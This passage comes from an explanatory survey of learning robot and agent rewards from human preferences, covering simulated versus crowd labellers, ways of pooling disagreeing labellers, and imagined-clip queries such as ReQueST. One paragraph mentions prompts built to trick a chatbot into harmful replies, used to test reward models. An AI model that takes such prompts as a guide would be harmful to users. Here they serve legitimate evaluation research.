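| Indifferent | Records a tie if the difference in total reward is below a threshold | Threshold above 0 |

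The noisy labeller errs mostly on close pairs, while the mistaken labeller errs equally often on close and obvious pairs. The mistaken labeller reverses 10% of its answers, which is twice the error rate expected if 10% of answers were random. The short-sighted labeller gives less weight to earlier steps. In a 25-step clip, the first step counts only 0.9²⁴ ≈ 8% as much as the last, and the final six steps carry half the total weight.

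The algorithms were PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method. Both learned fairly well from the oracle, skipping and indifferent labellers, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On Quadruped, the skipping and indifferent labellers produced better agents than the oracle.

Ties may help because the oracle turns tiny differences into definite preferences. If the reward model predicts 50% for a pair, a tie doesn't change the prediction, but a forced choice pushes the scores apart. Ibarz and colleagues saw a related effect in Enduro, where the score depends continuously on speed and nearly identical clips can differ by one point. Their reward model failed to reproduce many of the simulated labeller's choices between such clips. It still learned about important events such as crashes, and the agent played well.

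Lee and colleagues note that none of B-Pref's simulated labellers may exactly match a real person. The labellers also all share the benchmark's goal. The short-sighted one weighs the rewards differently, but none of them judges by regret or penalises a death that the score ignores. B-Pref therefore covers mistakes and near-ties much better than differences in labellers' criteria.

### People and programs on the same tasks

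The Walker study by Metcalf and colleagues tests more directly whether a program can substitute for human labellers. It collected about 280,000 answers from 2,033 people in 46 countries. Agents learned to stand, walk or run from ten rounds of 100 pairs, labelled with either the crowd's majority answers or an oracle's. The last labels arrived after 190,000 steps, and training continued to 500,000. The table gives each agent's average return as a fraction of the return from training on the true reward.

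| Part of training | Labels from | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to step 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to step 190,000 | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After step 190,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After step 190,000 | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The two sources gave nearly the same results while labels were still arriving. Afterwards, the agents trained on crowd labels fell behind, especially at standing.

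In the first round, when people and the oracle judged identical pairs, human labels led to higher returns on all three tasks. Shortly afterwards, the returns with human and oracle labels were 0.87 and 0.69 for walking, 0.66 and 0.54 for standing, and 1.01 and 0.96 for running. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the crowd's ties, which fits B-Pref's result on Quadruped. Agreement between labels was a poor predictor of how similarly the agents would perform. For running, the crowd and the oracle agreed on only 58% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected from random choices between two options, but the agents' returns were close.

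The study concludes that people find it harder to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, because agreement among the labellers rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, as measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement). People may have missed small differences that the oracle could measure, or they may have agreed on a criterion that the benchmark doesn't reward. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only one simulated robot, and the ten runs with human labels used the same pool of answers.

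### Which results carry over to people

With a simulated labeller, researchers know the true reward and can change one kind of error at a time. They can therefore test whether an algorithm recovers that reward from answers that follow a known rule, and which parts of the algorithm affect the result. But the number of labels the algorithm needs in such a test isn't a reliable minimum for how many it would need from people. Algorithms sometimes learn better from human labels than from the oracle's, as they did for Ant in 2017 and in the first round of the Walker study.

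Even the ranking of algorithms can depend on the simulated labeller. In the REED tests with flawless labels, SURF beat PEBBLE in nine of ten settings. When Cheng and colleagues averaged results over five error rates of up to 30%, PEBBLE beat SURF on all six tasks. SURF uses some of the reward model's predictions as extra labels, so it may spread the mistakes. The two papers used different settings, but a similar reversal occurred within the RIME tests. On Walker, Meta-Reward-Net scored 914 to PEBBLE's 877 with flawless labels, but 537 to PEBBLE's 692 with mistaken labels. The results varied widely between runs, so the exact margins are uncertain.

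There is weaker evidence that methods rank differently when people, rather than programs, supply the labels. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods that learn from stored trajectories and 100 to 500 human answers per task. The paper's own method, DPPO, trains a policy on preferences without a reward model. The other two learn a reward with the same kind of network but then use different learning algorithms, IQL and CQL. With human labels on six locomotion tasks, DPPO scored 79 on average, the IQL version 68 and the CQL version 62.

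When a program supplied the labels, DPPO and the IQL version performed much as they had with human labels, but the CQL version did far worse. It was already last with human labels, so the methods' order by average performance did not change, but a shift this large could reverse the order of methods that were closer together. A method can also fail with error-free simulated labels and do considerably better with human ones, so researchers who use simulated labels to screen methods could reject one that works with human labels.

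A human trial at the end of a paper rarely settles whether results obtained with simulated labels hold for human ones. Zhou and colleagues found that human and simulated labels helped about equally, but they did only one training run per task with human labels. Metcalf and colleagues point out that papers usually test human labels only on the method they propose. Such a trial can show that the new method works with people, but researchers would have to train the rival methods on human labels too to show that it still outperforms them.

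## Combining preferences from many people

Collecting thousands of labels usually requires many people. They learn the task from a page of instructions, work at different speeds and may want different things from the robot. A standard reward model has no information about who gave which label, and fits one reward function to all the labels.

### A hundred workers and thirty tasks

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 people to label clips from 30 tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand, Atari games and simulated driving. The workers were 18 to 45 years old, came from many occupations and had no experience with reinforcement learning or robotics. The labelling platform draws pairs of clips from a dataset, shows them on a web page and stores the answers in a shared database, which lets many people work at once. Most tasks received 2,000 comparisons. The clips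 of walking robots lasted four seconds.

As in the 2017 experiments, the instructions left little to the workers' taste. In the walking task, workers had to prefer a robot that walked normally over one that limped or was about to fall, even if the second robot travelled further. If both walked normally, workers had to choose the one that covered more ground, and they could call a tie only when these rules didn't decide between the two. The researchers provided five labelled and explained pairs for each task, and they asked people who judged Atari games to play for at least ten minutes first.

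To check quality, the team mixed in a small set of pairs with known expert answers and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also reviewed answers as they arrived and rewrote task descriptions that people had misunderstood. A check with few pairs can exclude many useful workers. If workers must get 16 of 20 check pairs right, someone who guesses passes only 0.6% of the time, but someone who labels 80% of pairs correctly fails 37% of the time.

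Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of these steps on one task, in which a car turns left at a junction. Crowd labellers judged clips with the task description alone, then with the worked examples, and finally with the filter as well. Their agreement with the experts rose at each step and reached 98%. However, the rules for this task are unusually precise (a car that finishes the turn beats one that doesn't, and average speeds within 0.2 metres per second count as equal), and the filter raises agreement partly by removing people who disagree. The result is good evidence that workers can apply an exact rule, but weaker evidence for tasks where they must judge whether a robot is walking "abnormally".

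Workers' uneven pace did not harm most of these labels, because the clips came from fixed datasets. During live training, however, slow workers leave the agent learning from an outdated reward model. Yuan and colleagues' live version queues 20 new pairs every 10,000 steps and refits the reward model after every 50 answers, without pausing the agent. It used 200 answers to teach the two-legged Walker robot to do repeated front flips. Pace also affects how much each worker's preferences count, because someone who answers three times as many questions has three times the influence on pooled data.

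The researchers then trained agents on the fixed datasets, using the learned rewards. The table shows results for one learning algorithm, IQL, with a plain neural network as the reward model. The scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert.

| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Simulated labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine walking-robot datasets, score | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
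| Six maze datasets, score | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Nine robot-hand datasets, score | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Three driving tasks, success rate | 70% | 63% | 71% |

Crowd labels did about as well as simulated ones. Nearly all of the gap on the robot hand comes from one hammering dataset, where scores varied widely across the three training runs. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the source of the labels. With another algorithm, TD3BC, and the same plain network as the reward model, crowd labels scored 51.9 on the walking robots, compared with 74.8 for simulated labels. With a transformer as the reward model, crowd labels scored higher, at 71.8 compared with 63.3.

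Yuan and colleagues also tested whether crowd labels are more useful when the pairs to be labelled are chosen by how much reward models disagree about them. Zhou and Biyik had found no such benefit. With 100 labels for the one-legged Hopper, chosen pairs gave a score of 63 and random pairs gave 43. Yuan and colleagues also report a gain on a maze, but two of the three maze figures are identical to results the paper gives for other experiments. The Hopper result is therefore more usable, although it comes from only three runs.

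### Three answers to one question

The simplest protection against mistakes is to ask several people about the same pair and keep the majority answer. Suppose three labellers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If five labellers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 94.2% of the time. If they all misread the instructions in the same way, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. A mixture of independent and shared mistakes is more realistic. Suppose everyone gets the same 10% of pairs wrong because a chair hides the robot's feet, and the remaining mistakes are independent. Three labellers who are each right 80% of the time overall then give a majority that is right 87% of the time, and adding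 more labellers cannot raise this above 90%.

Collecting three answers per pair also requires three times as many answers. A total of 6,000 answers could produce 2,000 majority labels or 6,000 single labels. By the measure of information used earlier, a single label that is right 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits, and a majority label that is right 89.6% of the time carries 0.52 bits. The single labels therefore carry about 1,670 bits in total, and the majority labels about 1,040. The single labels also cover three times as many situations. This calculation assumes that the reward model can learn from noisy labels and that all pairs are equally hard.

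Asking several people the same question is still worth some of the budget, because it is the most direct way to measure disagreement. The Walker study by Metcalf and colleagues asked 50 people about each pair, so it could show that agreement rose as training went on. A team that collects one answer per pair could get two more answers on a random tenth of its pairs and learn much the same thing for 20% more money.

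### When the labellers want different things

Voting helps when there is a right answer that people sometimes miss. Suppose instead that a robot shares a room with the people who train it. It can take a fast route past the chairs (A) or a slow one along the wall (B). For 60% of people, A is better than B by 1. The other 40% sit in the chairs, and for them A is worse by 10. The average difference is

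0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

so B is better by 3.4 on average. If everyone answers honestly and without error, 60% of the labels favour A. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in favour of A, and an agent trained on the result takes the fast route. More labels only make the 0.41 more precise.

Errors in people's choices would make the fitted gap more accurate here. If each person's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, people with a mild preference for A would pick it only 73% of the time, while those who hate it would almost never pick it. A would then get 44% of the labels, and the fitted gap would be 0.25 in favour of B. This gap is in the right direction but still far short of 3.4, because the formula treats all the answers as coming from one person with one set of values.

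*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an answer but isn't given to the reward model. Examples include the labeller's identity, their mood, and the criterion they were told to apply when a dataset combines several. The paper proves that a standard reward model deals with hidden context by following the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other options. This is the same as a majority vote when there are only two options, but with more it can rank one option above another that most people prefer.

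Suppose a third route, C, runs along the wall with frequent stops. The 60% who like speed rank the routes A, B, C, while the 40% in the chairs rank them B, C, A.

| Route | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, along the wall | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C, with stops | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons now puts B ahead of A by about 0.3, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A when only 40% do. Including C changed which of the other two came first, even though C is nobody's first choice. In preference learning, the options are whatever behaviour appears in the clips, so an agent that often stops and starts during training could shift the learned reward towards the slow route without anyone changing their opinion of the two main routes.

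The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If slightly more than a third of the people who like speed claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall below 60% and A would win. Paid crowd workers have little to gain from lying and rarely know how others answered, but tenants training the robot in their own building might have both the motive and the knowledge.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model does rank options by their average value if people's individual values vary around the average in the same way for every option, and independently between options. Small differences in taste might meet this condition. The example with the chairs does not, because people disagree much more about the fast route than about the wall. In general, no algorithm can recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. For example, if the people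 in the chairs lost 0.1 from route A instead of 10, A would be better on average, but everyone's error-free answers would stay the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count does not account for how strongly people feel. It replaces each person's value for an option with the option's percentile in that person's ranking and averages the percentiles. A loss of 10 and a loss of 0.1 therefore count equally if they move an option down by the same number of places. They point out that this can be a good thing, since a system that served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

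The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each option any value. Real agents produce some kinds of clip far more often than others, and many systems choose which pairs to show people. The exact rule will therefore differ in practice, but the problem remains because the labels record which option each person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

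### Predicting a range instead of a score

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is for the reward model to predict a distribution of values for each option. In one version, the network gives each option a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It then predicts

P(A preferred) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people split over an option whatever it is compared with, the model can explain this by making that option's σ large. A second version gives each option a probability for every value on a fixed scale, which can represent two opposed camps.

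The spread of values can serve as a warning that people disagree. One measure is r², the proportion of the variation in value that comes from differences between options, which is close to 1 if people mostly agree. The agent can also be made cautious by having it maximise a low percentile of the distribution. Suppose route A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and route B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A has the higher mean, but its first percentile is −1.7 and B's is 0.8, so an agent that maximises the first percentile chooses B.

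In a synthetic test, the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at face value. For the remaining options, half the people assigned double the face value and the other half assigned zero. The average value rises across the whole range, but the Borda count peaks at about 0.9 for options just below 0.8 and is only 0.55 for the top option. The standard reward model followed the Borda count closely, and the new method correctly predicted a wide spread of values for options above 0.8.

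The test with human labels used a chatbot dataset instead of clips of agents. In half of the comparisons, people judged which reply was more helpful, and in the other half, which was less harmful. The reward model was not given this information. On the mixed data, r² was 0.53, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 on the two halves, so the method detected the mixture. Siththaranjan and colleagues then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. The second version of the new method did so 32% of the time when it ranked replies by the mean of its predicted distribution, and 13% when it ranked them by the first percentile. Accuracy in judging helpfulness was 68% for the standard model and 66% for the first-percentile ranking. The improvement therefore came from using the low percentile, since predicting a distribution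 did not improve the choices by itself.

Cautiously maximising a low percentile protects the people in the chairs, who strongly dislike the fast route. But it would count against a minority who badly needed that route, perhaps because the robot brings their medicine, if everyone else slightly disliked it.

### Giving some labellers more weight

Other methods record who gave each answer and try to estimate whose answers should count for more. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) does this without any correct answers to compare against. Every labeller judges the same pairs of clips, voting +1 if they prefer the first clip and −1 if they prefer the second. The method calculates how strongly each two labellers' votes vary together, and weights the labellers by the main pattern in the resulting covariance matrix (its leading eigenvector). The final label is the sign of the weighted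 sum of votes.

The method works because good labellers agree with each other. If the first clip is better in half of the pairs and mistakes are independent, the covariance between labellers who are right with probabilities p and q is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

For two labellers who are right 90% and 80% of the time, this is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. For someone who guesses, it is zero when paired with any other labeller. The weights are therefore roughly proportional to 2p − 1, which gives 0.8 and 0.6 for the first two labellers and zero for the guesser. Someone who is right only 20% of the time gets −0.6, so the method counts their votes in reverse.

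Chhan and colleagues tested this with simulated labellers, most of whom were wrong on 15% to 40% of pairs. They created 100 random crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 labellers). The weighted vote had a lower error rate than a simple majority in about 90% of crowds, usually by up to four percentage points, and it nearly always beat the best individual labeller. The advantage was larger when the labellers varied more in skill.

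They then trained three simulated robots with crowds of 15. The weighted labels produced better agents on all three robots for a crowd picked because weighting reduced its errors by about four points. The agents' performance was closer for a crowd picked because weighting made little difference. The plotted averages leave out the best two and worst two of ten runs. The gain requires 15 answers to every question, so with real people the fair comparison would be with a reward model trained on 15 times as many questions, each answered once, which the paper doesn't test.

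*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) addresses the same kind of inconsistency without rating the labellers. It trains several reward models and combines their predictions based on the estimated confidence of each. In tests on simulated robots, this recovered the performance that existing algorithms lost when preferences were diverse.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a labeller

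Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, remove the need for repeated questions. Each labeller can judge a separate set of pairs, because the method learns the labellers' reliability and the reward function together. It adds one number to the Bradley–Terry formula, a trust value α for each labeller:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(S₁ − S₂)))

Suppose the reward model scores clip 1 higher than clip 2 by 2. A labeller with α = 1 should choose clip 1 88% of the time, one with α = 0 should choose at random, and one with α = −1 should choose clip 1 12% of the time. During training, a person's α rises if their answers agree with the current reward model and falls if they conflict. Answers from someone with a negative α are still useful for training, because their vote for clip 2 counts as evidence for clip 1.

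Two further steps keep training stable. The method rescales the trust values so that the largest always has size 1. It also multiplies each person's share of the reward loss by the size of their trust, which quickly reduces the influence of people who seem to be guessing. In tests on a walking robot, only the full combination produced agents that were both good and steady.

Hosseini and colleagues built the method into PEBBLE and tested it with four simulated labellers, three reliable and one who always preferred the worse behaviour. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the agent trained with their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. RIME, the filtering method, reached roughly half that success rate, and ordinary PEBBLE stayed near zero. The differences were much smaller when the fourth labeller guessed at random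 instead. The comparison favours the new method, because RIME was designed for scattered mistakes and doesn't use information about which labels came from the same person.

A labeller who is always wrong can be more useful than one who guesses. With 500 comparisons on Walker, a crowd of two reliable labellers, two guessers and one who reversed every preference led to a return of 533. When a third guesser replaced the reverser, the return was 263. The reverser was more useful than the guesser in three of four such tests, but the advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. Labellers who reversed their answers only some of the time were less useful, and the method gave their answers little weight.

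### Why agreement can't show who is right

The formula with trust values has a flaw that no amount of data can remove. Reversing the signs of all the rewards and all the trust values leaves α(S₁ − S₂) unchanged, so every predicted answer stays the same. For example, suppose three of four labellers say a robot should leave a room quickly, and the fourth says the opposite. The formula fits these answers equally well whether people want the robot to leave quickly and the fourth labeller is wrong, or people want it to leave slowly and the other three are wrong. The robot would head for the door under the first interpretation but stay in the room under the second.

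Crowd-PrefRL has the same problem. If every labeller's accuracy changes from p to 1 − p, both factors in (2p − 1)(2q − 1) change sign, so the covariance between two labellers with accuracies p and q stays the same. Chhan and colleagues therefore assume that most labellers share the intended goal.

Hosseini and colleagues build a similar assumption into the start of training. The reward model first scores every clip as zero and all labellers have equal trust values, so the first update works like an ordinary vote. The majority sets the direction, and the trust values then reinforce it. The method found the correct direction in all 200 test runs with three reliable labellers and one who reversed every preference, but in none of 200 with one reliable labeller and three reversers. When the reward model began with large random scores instead, the starting point could outweigh the vote, and the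 method found the correct direction in 36% of runs with the mostly reliable group and 62.5% with the mostly unreliable one.

A further test covered every mix of reliable, guessing and reversing labellers in a group of ten. The method was right in about 99% of runs when reliable labellers outnumbered reversers, and close to chance when the numbers were equal. Guessers hardly affected the result, so the method can work even when reliable labellers are a minority of the group, as long as they outnumber the reversers.

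A team that can't assume the larger group is right needs some information from outside the crowd, called an anchor. One example is the set of expert answers that Yuan and colleagues used to filter their workers. The anchor can be small if only the direction is in doubt. Eleven answers from a trusted person who is right 80% of the time would identify the correct direction about 99% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues leave such anchors to future work.

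The environment can also provide an anchor. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), the agent already receives a reward from the environment, and people speed up its learning by marking single actions as right or wrong. Each trainer has a consistency C, the probability that their mark is correct. If a trainer has marked an action right Δ more times than wrong, the agent multiplies its preference for that action by

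(C / (1 − C))^Δ

and then rescales the probabilities of the available actions. With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, the factor is 16. With C = 0.5 it is 1, so the marks have no effect, and with C = 0.3 it is 0.18, so praise counts against the action. The algorithm estimates every trainer's C and the best action in each state in turn, until both settle. Its starting guess about the best action comes from what the agent has learned from the environment's reward, so a trainer who keeps praising actions that earn little should lose credibility even if other trainers do the same.

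After each episode, the agent requests feedback only on the actions it is least certain are the best available. Erskine and colleagues tested this with four simulated trainers, whose marks were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. In a simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, the researchers measured the share of the training period in which the patient's blood glucose stayed in the healthy range.

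| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, and choosing the actions added 5 to 8 points. In the simple grid games, choosing the actions helped most when the agent had to pass through a narrow gap to succeed, and made almost no difference when many routes worked. The method stores a separate value for every state and action, so it would need substantial changes to work on a robot with a camera. It also can't be used in tasks that have no reward, where preference learning is most needed.

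The table lists what tells each method which labellers are right.

| Method | What labellers judge | Anchor | Labels in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, filter | Pairs of clips | Expert answers to some pairs | About 100 people |
| Chhan and colleagues | The same pairs of clips for everyone | Assumption that a majority share the goal | Simulated |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Separate pairs of clips for each person | Assumption that reliable labellers outnumber reversers | Simulated |
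| Erskine and colleagues | Single actions, right or wrong | Reward from the environment | Simulated |

All three methods that estimate reliability were therefore tested only on simulated labellers, whose error rate or rule stayed fixed throughout. A single reliability score per person can't capture how real workers get tired and learn, or that they may be good at judging a robot's gait and poor at judging its grip.

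### A minority that looks like bad labellers

These methods identify bad labellers by their consistent disagreement with the rest, but people who want something different also disagree consistently. The mathematics behind Crowd-PrefRL was originally used to detect "cartels", small groups that try to steer a vote away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues redefined the term to include any minority with different goals, because the two kinds of group look the same in the data.

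In a demonstration with Hopper, eleven simulated labellers wanted it to move forward fast and four wanted it to jump high. On 100 pairs of clips from an early stage of training, a line near zero separated the weights of the two groups. A weight below zero means that the method counts a vote for a high jump as a vote against it, even though the four labellers had made no mistakes about what they wanted.

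Trust values could have an even stronger effect in the room with the chairs. If everyone answered many questions about the two routes, the 60% who like speed would get a positive trust value and the 40% in the chairs a negative one. The model would then invert the labels from the 40%, so every label would favour the fast route. The simple pooled model kept the gap down to 0.41 because its data included the disagreement. The model with trust values would treat the crowd as unanimous and make the gap much larger. An expert filter has a milder version of the same fault, since it drops workers whose priorities differ from the experts' and so removes their preferences from the data.

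A minority can be detected only if the clips lead it to answer differently from the majority. Chhan and colleagues repeated the test later in training, when Hopper had learned to move fast and jump high at the same time. The clips with faster movement now usually had higher jumps too, so both groups gave the same answers and the weights no longer separated them. A team that looked for minorities only at this stage would conclude that everyone had the same preferences.

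Such pairs could serve as check questions. If one clip is better by every criterion people are likely to have, a careful labeller will choose it whatever their priorities, but a careless one will often miss it. These checks would remove people who guess without removing those who have different priorities. Pairs that involve a trade-off, such as a fast robot against a careful one, could then show what groups there are among the remaining labellers.

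Once a team has found the groups, it doesn't have to merge them. Chhan and colleagues simulated a crowd of 110 people who wanted speed and 40 who wanted height, then used a clustering algorithm to sort them by weight. The algorithm found two groups without the number being set in advance. Combining the answers within each group gave labels that were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority. Each group could then have its own reward function. Yuan and colleagues instead had workers compare clips of Walker on five fixed criteria, including speed and how human the movement looked. This let users adjust the robot's behaviour, much as they can with Torne and colleagues' method.

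Separate reward functions are enough if each person has their own robot. The people in the room with the chairs share one, so somebody still has to choose its route. That choice depends on how much the fast route bothers the people who sit there, which comparisons between the two routes don't measure. The team would have to ask them directly, for instance about how much longer they would be willing to wait if the robot kept to the wall.

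## Asking people to judge simulated behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, people judged recordings of things an agent had already done. A robot that has never been near a staircase produces no clips of stairs, so people have no chance to mark falling down them as bad. If the robot explores by trial and error, the first clip of stairs available to train its reward model may show it falling.

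A dynamics model can supply the clip before the real robot falls. The model is a learned simulator, usually a neural network, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A program can feed it one action after another to produce a video of the robot walking over the edge, without moving the real robot. A person labels the simulated fall, and the reward model learns to penalise it. The video has to be clear enough to judge, and because the program can generate unlimited clips, it has to pick the few worth a person's time.

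### How ReQueST invents a clip

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) used an optimiser to make the clips. Its method, ReQueST, starts with an agent acting at random in the training environment, with no labeller involved. The program learns from the agent's trajectories where episodes start and how each action changes the state, which together give any trajectory τ a probability p(τ). When the states are images, another network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image.

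The program then searches for a trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) roughly measures how useful a label for τ would be, log p(τ) measures how plausible the trajectory is, and λ sets how much plausibility counts. The search changes the states and actions in small steps that raise the total, much as training changes a network's weights.

Next, the labeller marks each transition in the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe, although Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons would also work in principle. Four networks learn to predict these marks. To calculate a transition's reward, the program averages the networks' predicted probabilities for each category, multiplies each average by a fixed value and adds the results. In one task, good was worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10, so a transition with average probabilities of 60% good, 10% neutral and 30% unsafe would get 0.6 + 0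 − 3 = −2.4.

Search, labelling and refitting repeat until the labeller is satisfied with the reward model. The agent then uses the dynamics model to predict the results of different action sequences, and the reward model to predict the total reward of each. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

Each round includes four searches, each with a different J. The table gives the typical result of each search in Car Racing, a video game in which the agent sees its car from above.

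| What J favours | Purpose | Typical clip in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the four networks | Get labels that are likely to change the model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Expose behaviour that the model overrates | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Low predicted reward | Add examples of danger and check that the model recognises them | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
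| Distance from clips already labelled | Cover behaviour that nobody has judged | The car stands still |

Searches for high reward or novelty can find errors that all the networks share, which searches for disagreement miss. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tests, an agent had to reach a goal region on a flat square. The first demonstrations ran up and to the right into the goal, so the reward model wrongly assigned high reward to going further in that direction. The early high-reward clips therefore showed the agent in the far corner beyond the goal. The labeller marked that corner neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent could act on it.

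### Realistic or informative

A clip can be useful because it is unusual, but the more unusual it is, the less it may resemble anything the agent will meet. Suppose clip A has a J of 5 and a log p of −10, while clip B has a J of 3 and a log p of −2. Under the simulator, A is about 3,000 times less likely than B (e⁸ ≈ 2,981). With λ = 0, this difference has no effect and the program chooses A. With λ = 0.5, the totals, J + λ log p, are 0 for A and 2 for B, so it chooses B. B has the higher total whenever λ is above 0.25.

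Reddy and colleagues also tested an extreme setting, λ = ∞, in which the program picks only a starting state and a series of actions. The dynamics model generates every later state, so the program can't place the car somewhere the model wouldn't predict.

No single value of λ worked best across all tasks. A low λ was essential on the flat square, where the agent had to learn about places it would rarely reach from its starting point in training. An intermediate value was best for handwritten digits. In Car Racing, λ = ∞ did best, because training and test conditions were the same and strange images are hard to label.

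In Car Racing, the ordinary search produced incomprehensible clips even at high values of λ, so Reddy and colleagues restricted it in two ways. Each clip had to start from a real frame, and the search could no longer generate later frames freely. The dynamics model represents the next frame as a weighted mixture of five possibilities, and the revised search could change only the actions and the weights, with a penalty for departing from the model's own weights.

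### Tests with a simulated labeller

On the flat square, the agent trained in one corner but started the final test in the opposite corner, close to a trap. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that could only show the labeller real trajectories from the training environment. One method gathered trajectories by following the current reward model, as in Christiano and colleagues' loop, and the other by acting at random. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The other two reward models correctly classified none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

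This test provides little evidence about learned simulators, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics into the program by hand. They also set λ to 0 and limited each imagined trajectory to one step. That step could end anywhere on the square, although the agent itself could move at most a hundredth of the square's width per step. In effect, each query was whether a chosen place was safe. They describe the setup as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should perform best. The test shows that people need to judge places the agent hasn't visited, but it doesn't show that a learned simulator can depict those places.

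When training and test conditions matched, ReQueST lost its advantage on the square and the digits, doing about as well as the other methods or worse, because real trajectories already covered what the agent needed to learn. It still did better in Car Racing under matched conditions, because the other methods produced repetitive clips that seldom showed the car off the road. Clips with low predicted reward contributed most to this result. Imagined clips can therefore help when the recordings omit something important, such as a new starting point or a rare accident.

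The labeller in all these tests was a program, which does not get confused or tired by strange pictures. In Car Racing, each imagined trajectory had 50 transitions, so one round of four trajectories needed 200 labels. A person would have to judge all 200 transitions by eye.

Unusual situations can also be informative when nobody has missed a danger. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a train that will hit people unless the driver switches tracks. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who refuses to harm a person by switching would both switch if the other track were empty, and both stay if it had more people on it than the current one. They would disagree only if the other track had some people on it, but fewer than the current one. Thousands of recordings of ordinary rail traffic might never include that case.

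*CRED* applies the same idea to the environment. Most methods search for informative behaviour in a fixed environment, but *CRED* also searches for environments in which a person's answer would reveal more. If the robot crosses a wide-open floor, the answer reveals nothing about how it should weigh a longer route against a scraped chair. A narrow gap between two chairs makes the person choose between them. The program can generate such a room if it can simulate how the robot would move in it.

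### Contractors at the cliff edge

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent has a first-person view of a 3D arena and has to eat apples by moving up to them. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

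Twenty contractors explored this world for eight hours each, 160 hours in total. Their instructions were to visit as many places as possible without falling, because the dynamics model had to learn about the whole arena and not just the way to the apples. They recorded about 15,000 trajectories of up to 15 seconds each.

The reward model needed only ten hours of human work. A contractor watched an imagined clip of 50 frames and used the mouse to draw a curve under it, called a *reward sketch*. The height of the curve at each frame was the reward. A value of 0 meant no apple in view, 2.5 a distant apple and 10 an apple right in front of the agent. The curve had to drop to −10 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, so the sketch reflected what was likely to happen next without relying on each contractor's own expectations.

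In the first round, one contractor sketched rewards for 500 clips of random actions in eight hours. The program then generated 100 clips with the highest reward it could find and 100 with the lowest, and one contractor sketched rewards for these in two hours. Rahtz and colleagues report about 90 seconds per sketch, but 500 sketches in eight hours is about 58 seconds each. Each first-round sketch contained about 40 reward values, whereas a comparison yields a single choice.

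The extra detail in the sketches helped the agent learn. When people instead marked moments as good, unsafe or neutral, as in the original ReQueST, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had hardly any good moments to learn from. With sketches, people can also give credit for approaching an apple, which many more clips show.

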